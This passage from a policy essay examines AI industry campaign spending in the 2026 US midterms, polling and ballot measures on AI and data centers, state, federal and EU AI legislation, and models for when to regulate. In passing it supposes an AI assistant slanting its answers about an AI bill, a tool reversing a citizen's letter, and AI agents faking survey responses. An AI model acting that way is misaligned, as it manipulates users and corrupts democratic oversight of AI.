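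The sums were large for a single issue, but Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, spent more, at $166 million. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk gave super PACs $486 million to back Republican candidates* puts Musk's donations at about four times the two AI networks' combined spending. His company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, but he has so many other political interests that nobody can say how much of his giving was about AI.

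### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who once worked for the software company Palantir, wrote the state's AI law. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was giving up. A committee in the Leading the Future network spent over $8 million against him, according to Scripps News.

The attacks prompted groups linked to Anthropic to support him, OPB's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) reported. Estimates of their spending vary, partly because they cover different groups. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* reports about $11 million from Public First's nonprofit arm, NDTV Profit gives $15 million for Public First, and Fortune (2026) gives $19 million for all the AI groups that supported him. A super PAC funded by Michael Bloomberg, the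 city's former mayor, spent $10 million supporting Micah Lasher, Nadler's chosen successor.

Lasher won in June with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you".

AI groups spent more to help Bores than to hurt him, although his defeat looks like a success for Leading the Future. If Bloomberg's money is added to the attacks, the two sides were not far apart, at about $18 million against $11 million to $19 million. Lasher also had Nadler's support. During the campaign, each AI network showed journalists a poll suggesting that its own advertisements were working, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Crediting the attacks with the result would require knowing how the people who saw them would otherwise have voted.

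Leading the Future also lost support because of the race. Brockman had given $25 million and planned to give another $25 million, but backed out after many OpenAI employees objected. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, said he would not donate again. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. If the super PAC wanted to keep AI regulation out of politics, its attack on Bores seems to have had the opposite effect, though it may have kept an experienced legislator out of Congress.

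### What a win rate can show

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of the time and Public First's 59%, which might suggest that the first network was better at winning elections. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were running in safe seats. Suppose it backed 40 candidates who each had a 95% chance of winning and eight who had an even chance. The expected number of winners, if its money changed no votes at all, would be

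40 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.5 = 42

That is one more than it got. Public First's record is no easier to interpret, because if all 17 of its races had been coin tosses, it would have won ten or more about 31% of the time.

The side with more outside money won 230 of 332 two-candidate races, according to PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard*, but this doesn't show that the money helped, because donors often give to candidates they expect to win. National trends also affect win rates. Only two of the 40 candidates whom Musk backed with at least $100,000 won, in a year when Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Leading the Future had the same problem in South Carolina, where a closely linked super PAC spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. She lost, although Donald Trump had carried the state by 18 points.

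Electing someone is also different from influencing them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida but came out in favor of state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. But a member of Congress who would have won anyway may still take a donor's call. Citizens Union's *How Big Money Lost and Small Donors Won* (2025) suggests that super PACs may have wanted this kind of access when they spent over $6 million on New York City incumbents with no strong opponent. Public First may also gain access from the more than $1.6 million it spent helping Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, survive a primary challenge.

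Access is probably more useful to the network that wants fewer rules. A federal law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. A few friendly senators can therefore help block or dilute a bill, while its supporters need a large coalition.

To detect this kind of influence, researchers would have to compare what members said about AI before they received help with how they later voted and which amendments they offered. They would also need to compare these members with similar ones who received nothing. Agreement with a donor proves little by itself, since donors choose people who agree with them. A change in position soon after a member received the money would be better evidence, especially if similar members did not change.

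### Bills that nobody proposes

Campaign money may have its largest effect by deterring legislators from introducing bills. A state legislator who watched the attacks on Bores might decide to work on housing instead, and no vote or filing would record that decision. Move to Amend's *The New Political Kingmakers* argues that candidates may soften their positions to avoid becoming a super PAC's next target. This is plausible, but the group campaigns against corporate money in politics and does not measure the effect.

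The interviews by Wei and colleagues hint that threats can influence officials before anyone carries them out. In 2023 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz announced that it would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who didn't. One expert reported that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. That is a second-hand account of what officials believed, and it doesn't show that anyone dropped a bill.

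The Bores race may have taught legislators that regulating AI can attract $8 million in attacks, but also that a rival part of the industry may pay for the defense. Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who were behind two of the most sweeping state AI laws, both won seats in Congress with Public First's help. But a legislator who counts on such help has a reason to avoid any rule that both networks would oppose, such as a tax on all large AI developers. Deterrence could then affect which AI bills legislators propose, even if they proposed more bills overall.

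Researchers could look for deterrence by comparing state legislators who plan to run for Congress with those who don't. Suppose that 20% of each group sponsored an AI bill in the year before the attacks on Bores, and that a year later the figures were 18% among those with plans to run and 25% among the rest. The raw numbers would show a fall of only two points. But if both groups would otherwise have moved together, the prospect of a campaign reduced sponsorship by seven points:

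(18 − 20) − (25 − 20) = −7

The November results would complicate such a study. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that voters' hostility to AI may now frighten politicians more than the super PACs do. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending went to contested general-election races, and the observers he interviewed thought public anger had scared the networks away from those races. To deter legislators, a network would need them to believe it would spend again.

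### Money from AI and influence by means of AI

Almost all of the AI industry's lobbying and campaign spending is an old kind of influence at a new scale. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes AI donors as following the example of the cryptocurrency, oil and drug industries. In any rich industry that a government regulates, companies can use their profits to buy weak rules, which can then increase those profits.

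The circularity problem differs from ordinary capture only where influence depends on what AI can do. One test is whether the influence would remain if the donors kept their money but nobody could use an AI system. The attacks on Bores would remain, but the website tool that reversed a Californian's letter about a merger would not, nor would an assistant that slanted its answers about an AI bill. Companies could also use AI to write tailored arguments for every member of a committee, or to work out which members are most likely to give way.

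Officials may let such influence in by using AI to read what lobbyists and citizens send them. To study comments on AI regulation, Tran and colleagues used Google's Gemini to extract the citations and Anthropic's Claude to classify those that simpler methods could not. An agency that did the same would depend on the products of companies it was supposed to regulate. As a safeguard, Tran and colleagues kept only the classifications that Claude rated as highly confident and coded the rest by hand. They then checked 623 of the classifications they had kept and found that 620 were correct. An agency could check factual labels in this way, but a slight bias in a summary of competing arguments would be harder to find because such a summary has no single right answer.

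Both kinds of influence support premise 4, that damaged processes control AI worse, because donors can pressure a legislature into weakening a bill whether or not AI wrote the lobbyist's letter. However, the two need different remedies. Campaign Legal Center wants fuller disclosure, stricter separation between super PACs and candidates, and an end to unlimited spending by corporations and billionaires. Those reforms could reduce the money behind the next political attack on a state legislator, but they would not affect the AI model that a legislator's staff uses to summarize a bill.

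## Surveys, ballots and statutes: whether public demand still becomes law

If AI had already weakened democracy too much for democracy to govern it, citizens would have stopped demanding control of AI, would be demanding it only because someone had manufactured the demand, or would be getting no result. The United States is a good place to check this because Americans answered many surveys about AI in 2026 and then voted, while Congress and the states were considering AI bills.

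### What voters said in November

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centers a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a "major" one. NDTV Profit reported that two-thirds of voters in the same poll said AI will harm society more than it will help.

The 56% who called the subject crucial or major are hard to interpret. The question combined AI with data centers, the warehouses of computers on which AI runs, so a voter who fears losing her job to a chatbot and a voter who objects to a noisy building near his house would give the same answer. The question also measured how much the subject mattered, not what voters wanted done about it, so an electrician hoping for construction work could have called it crucial too. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026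 elections* (2026) reports that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, but this is probably not independent confirmation, because American networks have long paid for exit polls jointly.

The issue looked minor before the election. In an October NBC poll, only 3% of voters named AI data centers as the country's most important issue, and campaign operatives in both parties told the New York Post that attacks on data centers were not working. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that the 3% was misleading, partly because voters mainly complain that data centers raise electricity bills, and many named the cost of living as their top concern. The two figures are compatible in any case, since someone who worries most about prices and second about AI counts only toward the 56%.

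Still, AI was not a top concern for most voters. *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (Boak, Yoo and Lodhi, 2026) reports a separate survey of midterm voters in which more than half called government corruption "crucial" to their vote, over twice the share who said the same of AI and data centers. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had turned against data centers too, so the issue no longer separated the candidates. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more willing to try such advertisements. The issue's low priority matters because legislators can safely ignore what a majority wants on AI if that majority votes on other issues.

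In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57% of Americans called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. About three-quarters saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and a third saw a high risk of human extinction. Yet half said AI was good for them personally.

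Concern about AI varies widely between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, half of Americans and half of Italians said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. The median across the countries was 34%. American demand is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure other governments face.

### Wanting control without trusting the controller

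It is less clear what Americans want done. *91% of U.S. Voters Want AI Regulated* (2026), a press release from the polling firm Verasight, reports the firm's survey of 2,840 voters. The 91% includes everyone who would accept some regulation, however light. A smaller majority, 57%, wanted "significant" regulation, including 51% of Republicans and 65% of Democrats.

When Verasight asked who should be responsible for AI safety, 43% chose the companies that develop AI, 28% the government and 26% an independent third party. These answers are compatible with the demand for regulation, since a person can hold companies responsible for safety and still want them regulated, but they show no agreement on who should oversee them. In a January poll by Fox News (2026), 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, a share largely stable since 2023.

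Voters also had trouble expressing the demand through a party. Newsmax's *Poll* (2026) reported on another NBC survey, from March, in which 20% of voters thought Republicans were better at handling AI, 19% thought Democrats were, and a third said that neither party was doing a good job. A voter who sees no difference between the parties on AI has little opportunity to reward or punish either for it in a general election.

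### Votes on data centers

Local ballot measures let voters act more directly. On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centers and sided against the industry in all but one, according to a Ballotpedia and CNBC count cited in Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for public hearings before the city approved large industrial projects. Other trackers use different definitions, and Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures.

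About half of the measures were in Ohio. Urbana and Hubbard banned data centers outright, with 76% and 77% of the vote. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, lists four other Ohio communities that banned only centers using more than 25 megawatts of power. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) describes a Kansas measure that placed a ten-year ban on centers using more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, which only another public vote can reverse. The article's headline is wrong, because the votes were local and many of the measures were temporary pauses, limits on energy use or nonbinding advisory questions.

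These votes show that a local majority can still overrule a rich industry on a question it decides directly. However, most of the voters were probably not asking for AI safety law. In an August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65% opposed data centers in their communities. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), written by the researchers who ran the survey, reports that when respondents explained their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. These answers may understate how much AI itself mattered, since someone who dislikes AI may mention the water supply because it seems more concrete. CBS found that voters who expected AI to do more harm than good were also the ones who opposed data centers.

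A town's power to refuse a data center doesn't let it require a company to test a model. If Urbana turns a data center away, the company can build it in another state and train the same model there. Local bans would restrain AI development only if enough places adopted them to make computing power scarce. Some analysts quoted by Free Press Journal expected projects to move instead.

Politicians responded to the opposition even before the vote. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said in 2025 that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centers. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, then found that the state was still issuing some, and Texas shut down the automatic system responsible. Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had said the pause was "in name only" and promised a moratorium.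 Texas voters could learn that permits were still being issued because an outside group had checked. It would be much harder for outsiders to find out whether an AI developer was following its safety plan.

### Whether someone manufactured the demand

One way to fake public demand is to invent survey respondents. Westwood demonstrated that AI agents can fill in online surveys, but they can't vote in Hubbard. The survey results also agree across methods. The CBS exit poll interviewed many voters at polling places, and the Fox poll reached most of its respondents by telephone. Machine-written responses might shift one online poll by a point or two, but they could not produce majorities of this size in all the polls.

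The other way is to change what real people think. If AI companies are using their assistants to make the public content with light regulation, they have had little success so far. PBS's *how data centers became a major issue in the midterms* cites Annenberg center polls in which opposition to data centers rose from 49% early in 2026 to 61% that summer.

Age differences also suggest that using AI does not make people complacent about it. In the Fox poll, 45% of voters under 30 said that AI had helped them, compared with 26% of all voters. Yet in the ABC poll, people under 30 were the most likely to call AI bad for society, at 65%. This evidence is weak because age groups differ in many other ways, and neither poll shows what young people would think if they had never used a chatbot.

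Campaigns helped create the demand. Democrats spent months attacking Republicans over data centers. Some of the demand also comes from inside the AI industry. Anthropic helped fund Public First's campaigns for stricter rules, and leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about their own technology. But people were also responding to events, including a series of AI-enabled cyberattacks during the year and the construction of data centers near their homes. Citizens who hold someone responsible for such events are doing what democratic accountability requires, even if a politician's advertisement first drew their attention to the events.

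The preferences are therefore partly endogenous, as Huq and Cuéllar would expect of any political preferences. It would be a worse sign if opinion moved toward the interests of whoever controlled the most persuasive models when events had given people no reason to change their minds. In 2026, public opinion mostly moved away from those interests.

### Who may write the rules

Most American AI law comes from the states. CCIA, a computer industry trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main national dispute has been over *preemption*, where federal law overrides state law on the same subject. The table draws on that article and on Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

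| Date | Step | Immediate result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill | States keep their powers |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | A Justice Department task force must challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" ones lose access to some federal broadband money |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House publishes a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None without a statute |
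| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission seeks comment on a statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws | None while it remains a proposal |
| 19 November 2026 | Representative Lori Trahan outlines a revised bill that would keep stronger state laws | None until Congress passes it |

The industry clearly lost the Senate vote, though the 99 to 1 margin probably exaggerates how strongly senators felt, since few want to be on the losing side of a vote already lost. Five months later the president pursued much the same aim by executive order, without Congress. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to do so. An executive order can direct federal officials but can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law is invalid. By the end of November 2026, neither the task force nor the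 trade commission's theory had produced such a ruling.

Colorado may be an example of pressure changing a law without a court ruling. In 2024 it passed a broad AI Act meant to prevent discrimination when AI helps make decisions such as hiring and lending. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court. Before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that relies mainly on notices. EPIC complained that it dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

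Colorado may have replaced the law because it feared the lawsuits, or because legislators decided that the first version was unworkable. The order of events doesn't show which. National polls also don't show that Coloradans wanted the specific requirements the state removed. Describing the replacement as capture would therefore be premature.

In Connecticut, by contrast, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI bill, SB 5, even though CCIA had opposed it at a hearing in March and written to him in May to ask for a veto, warning of a "fragmented regulatory environment". This counts against the claim that legislatures can pass only what the industry accepts, although CCIA's opposition was mild compared with the millions spent against Alex Bores. It is also too early to know whether the state will enforce the law against a company that resists.

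The industry has a case for one national rulebook. A company that sells the same model in fifty states may have to satisfy fifty definitions of an incident or a risk, which is easier for a large company than for a start-up. CCIA's economist estimated that preempting state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends more on his assumptions about growth than on the cost of complying with state laws. The argument for uniformity would justify a strict national rule as readily as a lenient one.

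### State laws for the most powerful models

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws aimed at *frontier* models, the most capable ones. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required safety testing and the ability to shut a model down, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's law is similar and takes effect in January 2027.

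Public demand did become law here, in a weaker form and about a year late. Defenders of SB 53 can fairly reply that a disclosure law is a sensible first step when nobody knows which tests work. Disclosure also gives the public information it needs to judge companies. But a state short of experts may be unable to act on what companies disclose.

### Europe's later deadlines

The European Union has passed a comprehensive AI statute, which the United States lacks, and this may suggest that a democracy can do so. The AI Act became law in 2024, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and fine their developers.

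The Act puts stricter duties on systems it classes as *high-risk*, such as those used in hiring or policing. Their providers must manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. These duties were also due to start in August 2026. But the EU amended the Act in July and postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

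The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote, so the postponement gives their providers until December 2027 to comply. France elects a president in spring 2027, so a campaign there could use a persuasive chatbot like the ones in the Harris and Trump experiments before its provider has to meet the high-risk duties. Other European rules still apply, including a regulation on political advertising that requires sponsors to identify themselves.

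Even when the duties start, they will leave a gap. The Act exempts tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that plans a canvassing route. More important, it covers only systems *intended* to influence votes. A general assistant that slanted its answers about an AI bill without that stated purpose would probably fall outside the category, though the rules for general-purpose models might still apply.

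The Commission justified the delay by saying that the technical standards companies need to comply were not ready, which is an ordinary reason for a law to move slowly. Companies had also lobbied for more time, and European governments were worried about falling behind the United States and China. If the missing standards were the real obstacle, finishing them should remove the reason for delay, and a second postponement after that would be much stronger evidence of industry influence. Either way, the delay weakened a law the EU had already adopted during the period when it was supposed to begin protecting elections.

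### Congress after the election

By 1 December 2026 Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI statute. In September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the midterms was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. The next day President Trump announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had signed a White House accord. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

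The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that broke its promise would risk embarrassment if someone found out. The accord fits the view of the 43% in Verasight's survey who would make companies responsible for AI safety, but not that of the 57% who want significant regulation.

The most advanced federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. It would require developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

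The original bill would have stopped states from imposing new substantive duties on developers in three areas: risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would instead set minimum standards that states could exceed. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report an incident, the original bill would have blocked a new state rule requiring a report within three days, while the revision would allow it because it is stricter. Some cases would be harder to judge. If a state law set a three-day deadline but applied to fewer companies, Congress or the courts would have to decide whether it was more protective than the federal law.

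Lau and colleagues reported that Trahan may advance the new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The full text had not been published by the end of November. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in January. With full attendance, they would need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a presidential veto would require 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans.

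The Senate has already reached such numbers on a bill about data centers. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance the bipartisan measure, which would, among other things, protect households from some of the centers' electricity costs. The bill still faced amendments and a final vote. Senators have not yet cast a comparable vote on testing or auditing frontier models, where voters' wishes are less specific and the companies' objections may be stronger.

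Some of the remaining obstacles have nothing to do with AI. Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming Democratic committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Popular proposals also fail in Congress for ordinary reasons. Large majorities of Americans have long wanted background checks for all gun buyers, and federal law still doesn't require them. The lack of an AI statute is therefore weak evidence that AI has damaged the process.

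The change in proposals is more informative. In 2025 senators considered stopping states from regulating AI for ten years, with no comprehensive federal law to replace their rules. By November 2026, after voters had shown their hostility to AI in an election, the leading House bill was being rewritten to preserve stricter state laws. If AI were steadily weakening public control, one would expect proposals to move toward weaker rules. But Colorado and the EU did move toward weaker rules after their laws had passed, when fewer voters were paying attention.

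## When to act: early rules, late rules and rules that trigger themselves

Legislators who have not yet regulated frontier AI have a reasonable argument for waiting, because nobody knows what a good rule would look like and a law passed now may address the wrong danger. In five years they would have better evidence, but if the four premises hold, the legislature may by then be less able to pass a law.

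### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, described the basic difficulty in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). Once people can see the need, change has become slow and expensive.

His example was the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the trouble with leaded gasoline. Today everyone knows the harms, but too much else depends on cars for anyone to change them quickly. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, restates the dilemma as a choice between early control, which fails because predictions are unreliable, and late control, which fails because the technology has become rigid.

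People as well as machinery can cause the rigidity. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points out that groups with an interest in a technology's survival form around it and obstruct effective control. The AI industry's campaign committees fit that description, so Collingridge's dilemma already covers much of the power channel.

He still thought control was possible. Since people will make mistakes about a new technology, he advised them to prefer *corrigible* decisions, whose mistakes they can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars often cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his advice, such as keeping several technical options open and avoiding dependence on a few very large units. By that standard, a government that buys all its AI from one supplier is taking a risk, even if the product is good.

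Croy objects that corrigibility costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much is worth paying for. In 1908 nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. He also thinks the dilemma is overstated because knowledge comes by degrees. In 1990 people could forecast the consequences of electric cars far better than anyone in 1908 could forecast those of gasoline cars. Knowledge about AI in 2026 is somewhere in between. Governments already know about faulty fraud detectors and false signatures on public comments, but they don't know what a decade of persuasive assistants would do to an electorate.

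### When the controller weakens too

In Collingridge's account, the technology becomes harder to change while the public that wants to change it stays much the same. In the circularity problem, the public and its legislature may also lose some of their ability to act.

A model with invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Imagine that a legislature gets one serious attempt at an AI law and can choose the year, *t*. Its chance of passing the law starts at 60% and falls by a fraction *d* each year:

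*p* = 0.6 × (1 − *d*)ᵗ

The law's quality, on a scale where 0 is useless and 1 is ideal, rises as legislators learn more:

*q* = 0.9 − 0.5 × (0.7)ᵗ

The legislature should choose the year in which *p* × *q* is highest. For example, if *d* is 25%, *p* is 0.45 and *q* is 0.55 in year 1, so the product is 0.2475. The table gives the product for four values of *d*.

| Year | Quality | *d* = 25% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 0 | *d* = −10% |
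|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.248 | 0.297 | 0.330 | 0.363 |
| 2 | 0.655 | 0.221 | 0.318 | 0.393 | 0.476 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.184 | 0.319 | 0.437 | 0.582 |
| 4 | 0.780 | 0.148 | 0.307 | 0.468 | 0.685 |

The best year to act is year 1 if the annual loss is 25%, and year 3, barely ahead of year 2, if it is 10%. Acting immediately is best only if the loss exceeds about 27% a year, so even someone who believes in the circularity problem may have reason to spend a year learning first.

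A legislature that doesn't know whether it faces the 25% loss or the 10% loss should lean toward acting early. If it acts in year 1 and the loss turns out to be 10%, it gives up about 7% of the best available result. If it waits until year 3 and the loss turns out to be 25%, it gives up about 26%.

With no loss (*d* = 0), waiting is always better under the formula, so the legislature should never act. This result is absurd because the formula ignores harm done in the meantime. If each year of delay also reduces the law's value by a tenth, the results for *d* = 0 become the same as those in the 10% column, and year 3 is best again.

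The model's assumption that legislators keep learning is also optimistic. They learn about AI partly from the companies that build it and from public debate that AI may distort. If quality stayed at 0.4 because nobody could find out what the systems were doing, waiting would bring no benefit, and any loss of ability would make year 0 the best time to act.

### Which case fits 2026

The last column describes a legislature whose ability to act grows, as it might when incidents make voters demand control. Much of what happened in the United States in 2026 looks like this. Opposition to data centers rose, and the leading House bill moved toward preserving strict state laws. In September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI development, though perhaps not quickly.

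The column assumes demand keeps growing, but demand that follows an incident can fade. Suppose the chance of passing a law is 60% in year 0, 90% after an incident in year 1, and then 45% and 30% in the next two years. The products are 0.24, 0.495, 0.295 and 0.219, so the best time to act is the year of the incident, even though legislators would write a better law later. A legislature in this position gains most by having a decent draft ready before the incident.

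Keith reports that at a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within 12 months, and the privacy advocate Alan Butler did not expect one either. Matt Schruers, who heads the industry group CCIA, expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive any law would be. Fiefia had withdrawn his own state bill earlier in the year and planned to reintroduce it.

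The argument from growing demand probably applies to rules that voters can see, such as limits on data centers. It applies less well when the details are technical and the debate comes after a law has passed, as in Colorado and the European Union, where the rules became weaker. One unusual election year is not enough to establish a trend for either kind of rule.

### Six doublings in a term

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

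METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tracks their progress by estimating the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a doubling time of 4.2 months, using METR's stricter measure of tasks completed 80% of the time. Anthropic reported roughly four months in June.

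| Doubling time | Doublings in a two-year House term | Doublings in a three-year preemption |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 8.2 | 12.3 |
| 4 months | 6 | 9 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 5.1 |

Six doublings multiply the length of a task by 64, and nine multiply it by 512. If the length doubles every four months, an AI that could manage a one-hour task when Congress suspended the states' powers could manage a task of about thirteen working weeks by the time those powers returned. The EU postponed its first high-risk duties by 16 months, which is enough time for four doublings at that rate.

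These figures have serious limits. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and by May 2026 the leading models had reached that level, so nobody could confirm from its tests that the trend was continuing. A correction in March had already cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The tasks are mostly in software, where success is easy to check, and doubling the length of task a model can complete does not double its effect on voters or legislators.

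Extrapolation also becomes meaningless over longer periods. Ten years of doubling every four months would be thirty doublings, or growth by a factor of about a billion. In June 2025, when senators were considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, Amodei argued that "in 10 years, all bets are off", according to Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push*. The argument against the moratorium depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can predict what states would face by its last year.

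Some political institutions are also slower than others. The federal communications regulator banned AI voices from automated calls within three weeks of the fake Biden calls, while California took about 15 months to enact a statute after the air board's disputed emails. The regulator acted quickly by applying an existing power to a new kind of deception. A legislature could therefore narrow the gap by giving agencies powers in advance, although agencies would then have more power to misuse.

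### If nobody acts again

Legislatures can also act early and leave room for correction. In their Knight Institute essay, Huq and Cuéllar expected successful democracies to muddle through in roughly this way. The tools differ mainly in what happens if no one makes a further decision. This difference is important under circularity because the legislature may be weaker by the time a rule needs another vote.

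A *provisional rule* stays in force until someone revises it. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thinks that research alone could take decades to produce mature ways of managing AI's risks. He recommends developing them the way AI companies develop products, by releasing an early version and improving it. He suggests that critics should worry less about whether a first attempt is rigorous and more about how often revisions follow and whether they settle the questions it left open.

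The model gives some support to this approach. Let the legislature try in year 0, when it has a 60% chance of passing a law of quality 0.4. If it succeeds, it tries in year 3 to raise the quality to 0.73. With *d* at 25%, its chance of passing the revision is only about 25%, but if it fails, the first law survives. The expected quality from year 3 onward is

0.6 × (0.4 + 0.25 × 0.33) ≈ 0.29

That beats the 0.2475 from the best single attempt. But a weak first law can satisfy voters and reduce the pressure for a better one. If *d* is 10%, starting early beats waiting until year 3 only if the chance of revision stays above about 40%.

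The agency or legislature must act again to strengthen a provisional rule, and companies can use each review to weaken it. But excluding companies would make the review worse, because they will often have the best evidence about what went wrong.

A *sunset clause* ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This protects the public from a bad rule that nobody repeals, but it lets opponents end a good one by blocking a single vote. If the law in the example lapsed in year 3 unless the legislature passed the improved version, its expected quality from then on would be 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.73, or about 0.11. The sunset clause would be the better choice if the first law did more harm than having no law, or if the approaching deadline made legislators pay attention and raised the chance of a revision to about two-thirds.

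American experience suggests that sunset clauses are more likely to end some laws than others. Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years in 1994, and the ban lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. The Patriot Act of 2001 gave the government new surveillance powers, sixteen of which were due to expire, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Two cases prove little, but they fit the expectation that renewing a restriction on an industry requires a new majority against organized opponents, while officials will lobby to keep a power they already use.

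A sunset can also limit a restriction on regulators, as it does with the FRONTIER Act's three-year preemption. When the period ends, the states regain their powers without a vote, and companies that want an extension must win it. Three years may be too long, as Fiefia says, but an expiry date is much safer on preemption than on a duty to test models.

A *trigger rule* is passed in advance and takes effect when a stated, measurable condition is met. It is based on the *if-then commitment*, an AI company's promise to adopt specific safeguards if a model shows a specific dangerous ability. Putting such a rule into law lets legislators agree on a strict measure while the danger still seems remote, without needing a second majority when it arrives.

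Lobbyists can then target the measurement. A company may argue that a test is flawed or keep a model just below the threshold. A fixed threshold can also become obsolete without any lobbying. The FRONTIER Act bases its threshold on the computing power used in training, so it would miss a persuasion tool like the small model that Hackenburg and colleagues made as persuasive as a far larger one. A threshold of 40 hours on METR's scale would have been little better in 2026, because METR's tasks could not reliably measure anything that long.

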